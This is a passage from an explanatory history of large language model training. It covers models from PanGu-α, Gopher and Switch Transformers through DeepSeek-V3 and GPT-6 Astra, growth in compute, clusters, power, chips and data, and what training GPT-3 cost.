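|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 207 billion | 258 billion in the corpus | 2,048, later 1,024 | – |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 4,096 | 1.6 |
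| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | January 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 4,480 in the cluster | 2.7 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 6,144 | 8.0 |

The estimates in the last column use the 6*ND* rule. PanGu-α has no estimate because the size of its corpus does not indicate how much text it was trained on. For Megatron-Turing NLG, 4,480 is the number of chips in the whole machine, and the training run may have used fewer.

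Huawei wanted a Chinese model. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) complained in *PanGu-α* that GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's API and had learned mostly from English. They trained their largest model on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips and moved half of the chips to other experiments partway through. The loss was still falling when they stopped at 2.49, compared with 2.58 for their 13-billion-parameter model. That is a small improvement for a model with 16 times the parameters. They ran few-shot tests only on the two smaller models, so the results give little idea of what the largest one could do.

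DeepMind saw language models as a step towards systems that communicate intelligently. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) credited GPT-3 with achieving the gains that scaling laws had predicted. DeepMind trained its own model, Gopher, for about 38 days but did not release it. Gopher beat earlier language models on roughly 81% of the tasks with comparable results. It improved most on reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less on mathematics and logic.

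Microsoft and Nvidia said they built Megatron-Turing NLG, a model three times the size of GPT-3, because larger models had kept getting better. Its results were underwhelming for its size. With examples in the prompt, it scored 87.2% on LAMBADA, compared with GPT-3's 86.4%, and 82.4% on HellaSwag, compared with 79.3%. It gained more on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where it scored seven points higher. DeepMind's Chinchilla results suggest that the gains were small because the model was trained on too little data for its size, about half a token per parameter compared with GPT-3's 1.7.

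Google trained PaLM to study how scale affects few-shot learning. The model was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter, too little text by Chinchilla's standard, but it performed well even for its size. In *OPT*, a paper on Meta's own large model, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) guessed that this was because PaLM's training text was better and more varied.

### More parameters for the same compute

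Google was also working on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer concluded from the scaling laws that adding parameters was valuable. In *Switch Transformers* (2021), they investigated whether they could do this while keeping the computation per token constant.

An ordinary Transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, the pair of large tables that expands a list of numbers and then shrinks it again. The Switch Transformer has many such blocks side by side, called experts, and handles each token in three steps:

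1. A small table of parameters, the router, turns the token's numbers into a probability for each expert.
2. The token goes to the expert with the highest probability and skips all the others.
3. The layer multiplies that expert's output by its probability. This connects the router's choice to the loss, so training can improve the router along with everything else.

A Switch layer with 128 experts has 128 times as many feed-forward parameters as a standard layer, but each token still passes through only one expert. Google's T5-Base has 0.2 billion parameters and the matching Switch model has 7 billion, yet both need about 124 billion operations per passage.

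Left alone, a router tends to pick favourites, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Fedus and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss, proportional to

*N* × (*f*₁*P*₁ + *f*₂*P*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ),

where *N* is the number of experts, *f* is the share of tokens that went to each expert and *P* is the average probability the router gave it. The penalty is lowest when every expert gets an equal share. Each expert also has a fixed capacity, and tokens that arrive after it is full skip the layer. This typically happened to fewer than 1% of them.

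The largest Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. But Patterson and colleagues calculate that Google trained it on 1,024 chips in 27 days, with about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. It reached a given loss four times faster than T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters.

The extra parameters did not entirely replace computation. On SQuAD, a reading test, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model scored 87.7, while a related model with 395 billion parameters and about ten times as much computation per token scored 89.6. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how good a sparse model is.

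The state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and was trained on 4.9 terabytes of text and images. It was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each input, so training it did not necessarily take ten times the compute.

Google's GLaM was a more direct challenge to GPT-3. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argued that making dense models even larger was becoming prohibitively expensive. The model had 1.2 trillion parameters, with 64 experts in every second layer, and sent each token to the best two, so each token used only 96.6 billion parameters, about 8% of the total. Google trained it on 600 billion tokens with 1,024 chips. It beat GPT-3's average over 29 tests, scoring 68.1 to GPT-3's 65.2 with several examples in the prompt.

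Du and colleagues emphasise that GLaM took a third of the energy GPT-3 did. Sparsity can't be the reason, because GLaM processed twice as many tokens and its total training compute was slightly higher than GPT-3's:

6 × (9.66 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

GLaM's energy saving over its full training run came from newer chips and software. An earlier point in the run, at 280 billion tokens, is a fairer test of the design. By then GLaM already matched or slightly beat GPT-3, with a sixth of the energy and about half the compute. Sparsity explains roughly a factor of two of that energy saving, and better hardware and software explain the other factor of three.

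A sparse model still has to keep all its experts in memory. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more chips and that serving the model is expensive when few people use it.

### Versions that outsiders could study

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released a 20-billion-parameter model in early 2022. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that safety researchers needed access to large models because many abilities did not appear in small ones. They did not think keeping a model private was enough to prevent misuse.

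EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 Nvidia A100s, about a hundredth of the number of GPUs in the cluster Microsoft built for OpenAI. The group lacked the computing power to search for good training settings, so it interpolated between the learning rates published for two GPT-3 models and copied GPT-3's batch size. The run of 150,000 updates covered about 470 billion tokens. Partway through, the group found a small mistake in the code, but it was too late to start again. Later small-scale tests suggested the mistake made no difference.

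Meta closely copied GPT-3 with OPT-175B, which had the same number of parameters, layers and attention heads, and trained it on about 180 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues at Meta wanted more people to be able to study such models and help decide what responsible use meant. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters and gave researchers access to the full 175-billion-parameter model on request.

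The 992 A100s that Meta used did roughly half as much work per second as ten thousand of GPT-3's V100s would have done. With no interruptions, a run of GPT-3's length would have taken them about a month. OPT-175B took two. Meta published the team's logbook along with the code, and the paper summarises what went wrong:

- Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and probably more than 70 automatic ones. The team took over 100 servers out of use.
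- The loss sometimes shot upwards. The engineers would then go back to an earlier saved version, lower the learning rate and try again.
- They switched to a simpler optimiser during the run, found that progress quickly stalled, and switched back.

OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks when the prompt contained no examples, but did worse on average when it contained some. Another company could evidently reproduce GPT-3's training method from the published paper, although it needed a thousand of the best chips available to do so.

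BLOOM relied on public money. The French government gave time on its Jean Zay supercomputer to BigScience, a collaboration that began around the AI company Hugging Face and language researchers in France. *BLOOM* (2022) describes more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, hundreds of whom contributed directly. The participants objected that a few wealthy companies controlled large models and trained them mainly on English. Their model had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They trained it on 366 billion tokens using 384 A100 GPUs. The model card reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023) gives its planned release date as July 11, 2022.

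### New companies

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two names on the scaling-law study. Anthropic raised $124 million that May, about as much as OpenAI had received from all its donors as a nonprofit.

Anthropic argued that it had to train the most capable models itself to study their safety. It built the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public in March 2023. Amodei reportedly made a similar case for GPT-3, that careful developers should be ahead. The weakness in both arguments is that a careful company at the frontier also gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

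Elon Musk entered the field later. He incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The company's stated aim was to understand the universe, and it pursued this by buying large numbers of chips. In 2024 it opened a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, ten times as many GPUs as the cluster Microsoft had built for OpenAI.

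### Why Google did not move first

Google's delay was not due to a shortage of machines. The company designed its own chips, and by the end of 2019 it had trained its chatbot Meena with more than a third as much compute as GPT-3 required. In 2017, DeepMind had used about two thirds as much compute as GPT-3 required to train AlphaGo Zero. Google researchers had also invented the Transformer, the architecture GPT-3 used.

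Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in 2020 that Google's leaders did not believe in scaling. In his account, Google Brain was too practical to gamble on it, while DeepMind, and particularly its head, Demis Hassabis, expected to reach general intelligence by recreating the brain's functions module by module. He argued that OpenAI, with far less money and fewer people, could not win that way, so it bet on scaling, which its rivals dismissed. Branwen expected the rivals to be too proud to change course until it was too late.

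Google Brain's large language training runs did not keep growing after Meena. GShard used about an eighth of Meena's compute in April 2020, and the Switch Transformer used about three quarters in October, months after GPT-3 appeared. Fedus and colleagues, who developed the Switch Transformer, accepted that scale helped and cited the scaling laws as their guide. But they used those laws to look for a cheaper kind of model, even though Google could have afforded a much larger run.

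DeepMind fits Branwen's account less well. It trained Gopher, which has 60% more parameters than GPT-3, in November and December 2020, only about six months after OpenAI's paper. It had already spent several months gathering the training text. DeepMind then waited a year to publish, so in 2021 it looked much further behind than it was. Branwen later acknowledged that both laboratories had moved a long way towards scaling since May 2020, and that DeepMind had done so quickly.

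Google was reluctant to release the AI models it had. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told employees that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to be more conservative. In late 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had invested too little after the Transformer paper and had been too scared to release chatbots to the public because they say dumb things.

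Brin was speaking with hindsight, and Dean was defending a delay that had just become embarrassing. Still, their comments and the dates of the training runs indicate that Branwen was largely right about why OpenAI was first to train a model like GPT-3, and that after 2020, caution about releasing models explains more of Google's absence than disbelief does.

### ChatGPT and the merger

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, on November 30, 2022. Its release made caution much riskier for Google, whose search business depends on people asking it questions. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, but a promotional example contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

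In April 2023, Google merged Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory, Google DeepMind. Hassabis, whom Branwen had singled out as a doubter, led the new laboratory and was now in charge of Google's largest training runs. Brain had previously trained PaLM and DeepMind had trained Gopher, each with its own teams and its own share of the company's chips. Their first major joint project was Gemini, which Google announced that December.

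### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, was short of chips because US export controls kept Nvidia's best products out of China. It trained on H800s instead, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

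DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, describes it as a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and puts its test results level with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a fifth as many chips as OpenAI's 2020 cluster had. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the chip-hours and calculates their cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

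| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Some people doubted these numbers, but the chip-hours are believable. Counting only the parameters that each token uses, pretraining took

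6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about ten times GPT-3's training compute. To finish in 2.664 million hours, each chip had to average about 340 teraFLOP/s. That is 14 times what a V100 managed on GPT-3, but it is reasonable for an H800, especially as DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with one-byte numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes its own estimate from general formulas and gets 2.5 million hours.

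The $5.6 million figure is accurate as the cost of renting the chips for the final training run. DeepSeek itself excludes earlier research and experiments with the architecture, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying a cluster. High-Flyer had built one with 10,000 A100s before DeepSeek existed. Comparing the figure with another company's whole AI budget is misleading because that budget covers years of work, not a single training run.

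Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on H100s, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judges its performance to be similar or worse. The two models were trained on about the same amount of text, but Llama is dense, so it uses all its parameters for each token, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. That difference alone is enough to account for the gap in chip-hours. DeepSeek's biggest reduction in chip-hours therefore came from using only some of the model's parameters for each token, an approach Google had tried in 2021, though it took a lot of engineering to make it work this well on chips with slow connections.

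*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) contrasts the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train the model with the tens or hundreds of thousands that Google, Meta, xAI and others had installed. The comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage, because the rivals' figures are for entire clusters and DeepSeek's is for one training run. But few people in 2024 expected a model this good from so few chips.

DeepSeek also published the model's parameters and released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and were some months behind the strongest closed models from American companies.

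## How training runs grew from 2020 to 2026 and what limits them

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Our World in Data, which charts figures from Epoch AI's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 3,000 times GPT-3's training compute. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run, so raising any of the four increases it.

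Chips have a higher rated speed at lower precision because they can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good model to compare with GPT-3 because Meta published the details of the training run. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s for 72 days.

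| | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 (inferred) | 16,000 | 1.6 times |
| Rated speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | 125 | 1,000 | 8 times |
| Utilisation | 20% | 40% | 2.04 times |
| Days | 14.8 (calculated) | 72 | 4.86 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 127 times |

Faster chips contributed most to the growth and extra chips least. The split between extra chips and longer runs is uncertain. If GPT-3 used 5,000 chips for 30 days, the number of chips rose 3.2 times and the length of the run 2.4 times, but the total increase is the same. Both runs used 16-bit numbers, so lower precision did not contribute.

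### Growth rates for the leading machines

Two training runs are too few to show a trend. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied machines rather than models. They searched Google for phrases such as "GPU cluster", one 12-day window at a time, used GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. They also drew on company announcements and existing lists. They included a machine if it stood on a single campus, had chips suited to AI training and reached at least 1% of the speed of the fastest such machine at the time.

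The resulting dataset covers about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. The growth rates come from the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Their speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6. Power demand doubled each year, rising more slowly than speed because computation per watt also rose by about a third a year.

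Most large training runs take place on companies' machines, and those grew faster, at 2.7 times a year. If each chip counts at its fastest precision, the rate is 3.0. The gap between the two rates is a factor of about 1.1 a year, and it comes from lower precision. Over six years it compounds to 1.9, close to the one doubling that 8-bit arithmetic offers. The largest runs also became 1.4 times longer each year, so training compute should have grown by

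3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2 times a year.

An earlier study that counted the training compute of the models themselves also found that it grew by a factor of 4.2 per year. At that rate, training compute rises 74-fold in three years. The number of chips rises only about fourfold over the same period.

Pilz and colleagues assumed that utilisation, the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves, stayed at 40%, so it adds nothing to growth in their calculation. Utilisation doubled between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, but it can't double many more times because no chip can exceed its rated speed.

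The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity and about half of the machines used for the 25 largest training runs. It includes few of Google's chips, because Google says little about where it puts them. The rate is based on 57 machines, so one missing machine could noticeably change it.

### The largest runs

| Model | Released | Chips used in the run | Training compute (FLOP) |
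|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Not disclosed; at most 10,000 if it used only Microsoft's cluster | 3.1 × 10²³, calculated from disclosed figures |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Not disclosed | 2 × 10²⁵, estimated |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,000, disclosed | 4 × 10²⁵, calculated from disclosed figures |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | – | 5 × 10²⁶, estimated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | More than 100,000, according to Nvidia | 9.4 × 10²⁶, estimated |

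Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, with 400,000 more to come (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He did not give a date or a purpose for the additional 400,000, or say whether they were for Astra (박, 2026, *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*). His post named the product as "NVLink72", a rack of 72 GPUs, but he must have been counting GPUs, because 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million of them.

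Huang's number fits the estimate of training compute. Each of these GPUs has a rated speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need

9.4 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 9.4 million seconds,

or 109 days, and about half that with 8-bit numbers. This is only weak confirmation, since Epoch AI may have used Huang's number to make its estimate.

Growth in the largest known training runs seems to have slowed recently. Astra came out 14 months after xAI's Grok 4 and used only 1.9 times as much training compute, compared with the roughly 6.5 times expected from Epoch AI's long-run growth rate of fivefold a year. But about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven models with the highest known training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic had more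 computing power than xAI or Meta's AI laboratory at the end of 2025, so it is probably missing from this group more because of incomplete data than because its training runs were small.

These totals also include post-training, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. A higher total therefore doesn't necessarily mean a longer or larger pretraining run.

### The largest clusters

Epoch AI tracks data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and converts their different chips into the equivalent number of H100s. The table combines its list of record-holders with its latest figure for Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*). All capacities are estimates.

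| Date | Data centre | Owner | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX, which now includes xAI | 1,475,000 |

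By the same measure, Microsoft's ten thousand V100s of 2020 were worth about 1,250 H100s. Colossus 2 is nearly 1,200 times as fast.

The computing power of the leading machine has grown about 3.3-fold a year since Colossus 1 opened, doubling about every seven months. That is faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth that Pilz and colleagues measured. Extending their trend, they expected the leading machine to reach 500,000 H100 equivalents in June 2026 and one million a year later. Prometheus passed 500,000 by May, and Colossus 2 had passed one million by November.

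A cluster's size is a poor measure of the computing power used in any one training run. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. Some clusters also have several users. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the start-up Reflection all use Colossus 2 alongside its owner.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Astra's 100,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, a seventh of that total. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to answer users and the other half for research and training. At least in 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

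### Power

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by then, and it made two estimates for one of those limits, power.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
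| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside a run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Training compute has so far grown at roughly the assumed rate of fourfold a year. Growth at that rate from Llama 3.1 would reach about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026, slightly below the estimate for Astra. Even the lowest figure in the table is ten times the Astra estimate.

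Epoch AI expected power to run short first. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,700 including its share of the processors, network, cooling and power distribution. The 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 therefore needed 27 megawatts. Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts. Few factories use more than a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), and Pilz and colleagues knew of no data-centre campus above that level in early 2025.

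In 2024, Epoch AI thought campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were possible by 2030. The first arrived well before then, and Epoch AI put New Carlisle at about 1.1 gigawatts in 2026. SpaceX has requested up to 6 gigawatts for a planned campus in Arizona, but that project is far from certain. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay its vote, and SpaceX may need gas turbines to cover a gap in power supply.

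Supplying power is difficult partly because large power stations take longer to build than data centres. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but the most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. Developers can avoid this delay by installing turbines on site or buying power from an existing plant, as Amazon did with a nuclear station in Pennsylvania. Two utilities objected to Amazon's plan to buy more, arguing that it avoided the shared costs of the grid.

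More efficient chips also slow the growth in demand for electricity. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's estimated computing power rose about 17-fold, while its power capacity rose more than ninefold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, so it got nearly twice as much computation from each watt.

### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough power in one place can split a training run between data centres. If the sites divide the work by data parallelism, they only have to exchange gradients, once per update.

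For a model with a trillion parameters, gradients stored as two-byte numbers take up 2 terabytes. If two sites have five seconds to swap them, each must send

(2 × 10¹² × 8 bits) / 5 seconds = 3.2 terabits a second.

That is a lot for an ordinary internet connection, but Epoch AI expected links between large data centres to reach 4,000 to 20,000 terabits a second. Distance adds little delay, because light crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about five thousandths of a second. Epoch AI concluded that finding the power would be harder than connecting the sites.

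Google trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple data centres, and Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were also trained this way. With multi-site training, the size of the largest single data centre no longer limits the largest run. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 one company might draw 2 to 45 gigawatts from sites across the United States for a single run. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how fast data centre capacity will grow or what share of it the largest company will control.

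### Chips and memory

A modern AI chip has a piece of silicon called the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, which supply the numbers. Manufacturers join them on a shared base in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that packaging and memory were limiting production, and its *Data Insights* reached the same conclusion about 2025. There were enough logic dies, but too little packaging capacity and memory.

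AI chip production has still grown quickly. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that this computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 and that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of it.

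The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's latest figure. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in quantity. Meanwhile, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Those chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and more than all of Colossus 2.

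A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's for a while. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. (DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it might have had more than OpenAI.) Together the five have about 40% of the world total, so they can still increase their share. Once they no longer can, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production allows.

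Training also competes with serving customers for chips. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. A company short of chips may have to choose between a larger training run and serving more users, which brings in revenue sooner.

Chips are a tighter limit than power in China because of US export controls. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest, but its capacity is roughly 7% of Colossus 2's, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028, despite China's abundant energy.

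### Text

The compute-optimal amount of training text grows only with the square root of compute, so text runs out more slowly than it would if the two grew in proportion. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run with as much compute as Astra's would need about 56 trillion tokens for a dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are only illustrative, because OpenAI has not published Astra's design and part of its compute went to post-training. Llama 3.1 had already used about 15 trillion tokens with less than a twentieth of Astra's compute.

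Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text, or roughly 700 trillion tokens. It thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Such a run would need around 820 trillion tokens by the same rule, more than the indexed web held at the time. Epoch AI expected the web to grow by half and thought images, audio and video might triple the supply. Developers can also train on the same text more than once.

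The total includes text of widely varying quality. OpenAI discarded most of the web pages it collected for GPT-3, and a company that is equally selective will run short of text much sooner. Epoch AI's estimate of usable data ranges from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, which is too wide to be much help in planning a training run. Text written by AI models could add to the supply. Reinforcement learning also produces training examples as the model attempts tasks, so growth in post-training requires less human writing than growth in pretraining does.

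### Delays inside a run

Even with unlimited chips, a training run can't finish instantly. A network has to work through its layers in order, and each update has to wait for the one before. Extra chips stop helping much once the batch reaches its critical size, so the number of updates has a floor, and so does the length of the run:

shortest run = (tokens / largest useful batch) × shortest time per update

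At GPT-3's batch size of 3.2 million tokens, training on 56 trillion tokens would take 17.5 million updates. To finish in 109 days, the cluster would have to complete an update about every half-second. A batch ten times larger would allow more than five seconds per update. Larger models have more layers and need more exchanges between chips, which raises the minimum time per update, so batches have to keep growing for the run to finish on time.

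Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall, and its lowest estimate, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is about 3,000 times Astra's training compute. Developers will probably be limited first by how long they are willing to wait. A company that commits its best cluster to one run for a year can't use the better methods and chips that appear in the meantime, so Epoch AI doubted that runs would exceed a year. If runs kept getting 1.4 times longer each year, the largest would last about 16 months by 2030, according to Pilz and colleagues. If runs stop getting longer, companies will have to make their clusters 4.2 times faster each year, instead of 3.0, to keep training compute on its past trend.

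## What a frontier training run costs and who pays

The cost of GPT-3 can be counted in four ways, with very different results. The chips lost about $2 million in value during the training run. Renting them for the run would have cost about $5 million. The whole project, including experiments and salaries, cost perhaps $8 million, and the cluster cost roughly $240 million to buy. Comparisons between models often go wrong because they use a different kind of figure for each model.

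### Four prices for GPT-3

The rental price is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an hourly rate. GPT-3 took 3.55 million chip-hours, whether OpenAI used ten thousand chips for 14.8 days or fewer chips for longer. OpenAI has not said what it paid. In June 2020, *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an article from the cloud company Lambda, used the cheapest three-year rate its writer could find for a V100, about $1.50 an hour. At that rate,

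3.55 million hours × $1.50 ≈ $5.3 million.

Lambda itself estimated $4.6 million, because it assumed the chips ran slightly faster than they did. A three-year rate is reasonable even for a run of a few weeks. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, asked cloud companies for quotes and found that large customers could pay far less than the published prices.

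A company that owns its chips still has them after the run, so its cost is the value they lose in the meantime. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar, and Cottier and colleagues put the loss at about 28% a year. They start from the purchase price, which was $11,458 for a V100 in 2018. They multiply it by 1.69 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers:

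$11,458 × 1.69 × 1.23 ≈ $23,800 per chip, or $238 million for ten thousand.

By spring 2020 the V100 had been available for about 1.7 years, so by this method each chip was worth 57% of its original price. Ten thousand of them would lose another 1.3%, or about $1.8 million, in 14.8 days. Electricity would add only $129,000, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour for the 1,287 megawatt-hours that Patterson and colleagues calculated.

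Of the four figures, only the purchase price depends on how many chips OpenAI used at once. Five thousand V100s would have cost $119 million. Microsoft may have paid less than the 2018 price because it was buying in bulk two years after the chip came out. Cottier and colleagues consider their purchase estimates accurate to within a factor of two.

The cost of developing a model includes the work before the final run. The seven smaller GPT-3 models took 14% as much compute as the large one, and Meta's team put the full cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its main run. From such evidence, Cottier and colleagues estimate that a project uses 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. That gives a hardware cost of about $4 million for GPT-3. For staff costs, they assume that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the model and earned $330,000 a year,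 including shares. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total development cost across the four models they studied this way, which implies a total of $6–9 million for GPT-3.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the chips for the final run | $5.3 million | – |
| Depreciation and electricity for the final run | $1.9 million | $40 million |
| Buying the cluster | $238 million | $800 million |
| Full development, with depreciated hardware | $6–9 million | $140–190 million |

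Big Technology described GPT-3 as a project costing tens of millions of dollars, which is more than any of these figures except the purchase price. The project could have cost that much if OpenAI paid rental prices and ran many experiments. Renting four times the final run's compute at $1.50 an hour would cost $21 million, before salaries.

These are all rough estimates. Meta's OPT-175B provides one check on them, because the team recorded the length of the run and its cost of $2,500 an hour, which comes to $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million for renting the chips and $0.7 million for depreciation and electricity.

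### Why someone has to pay for the whole cluster

A laboratory can rent ten thousand chips for two weeks only if someone has already bought them and connected them in one place. At $1.50 per chip per hour, the owner of a $238 million cluster needs about 22 months of continuous rental to earn back the purchase price, not counting the building and electricity. The chips also lose more than a quarter of their value every year, so the owner wants a customer who will commit to years of use.

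Donations to OpenAI had totaled roughly $135 million, much less than the estimated price of the cluster. Microsoft paid for the cluster, and OpenAI became a long-term customer by promising to use only Azure. This spared OpenAI the upfront cost but left Microsoft with the risk that nobody would want the chips later. Most financing since then has been about who takes that risk.

### How fast costs have grown

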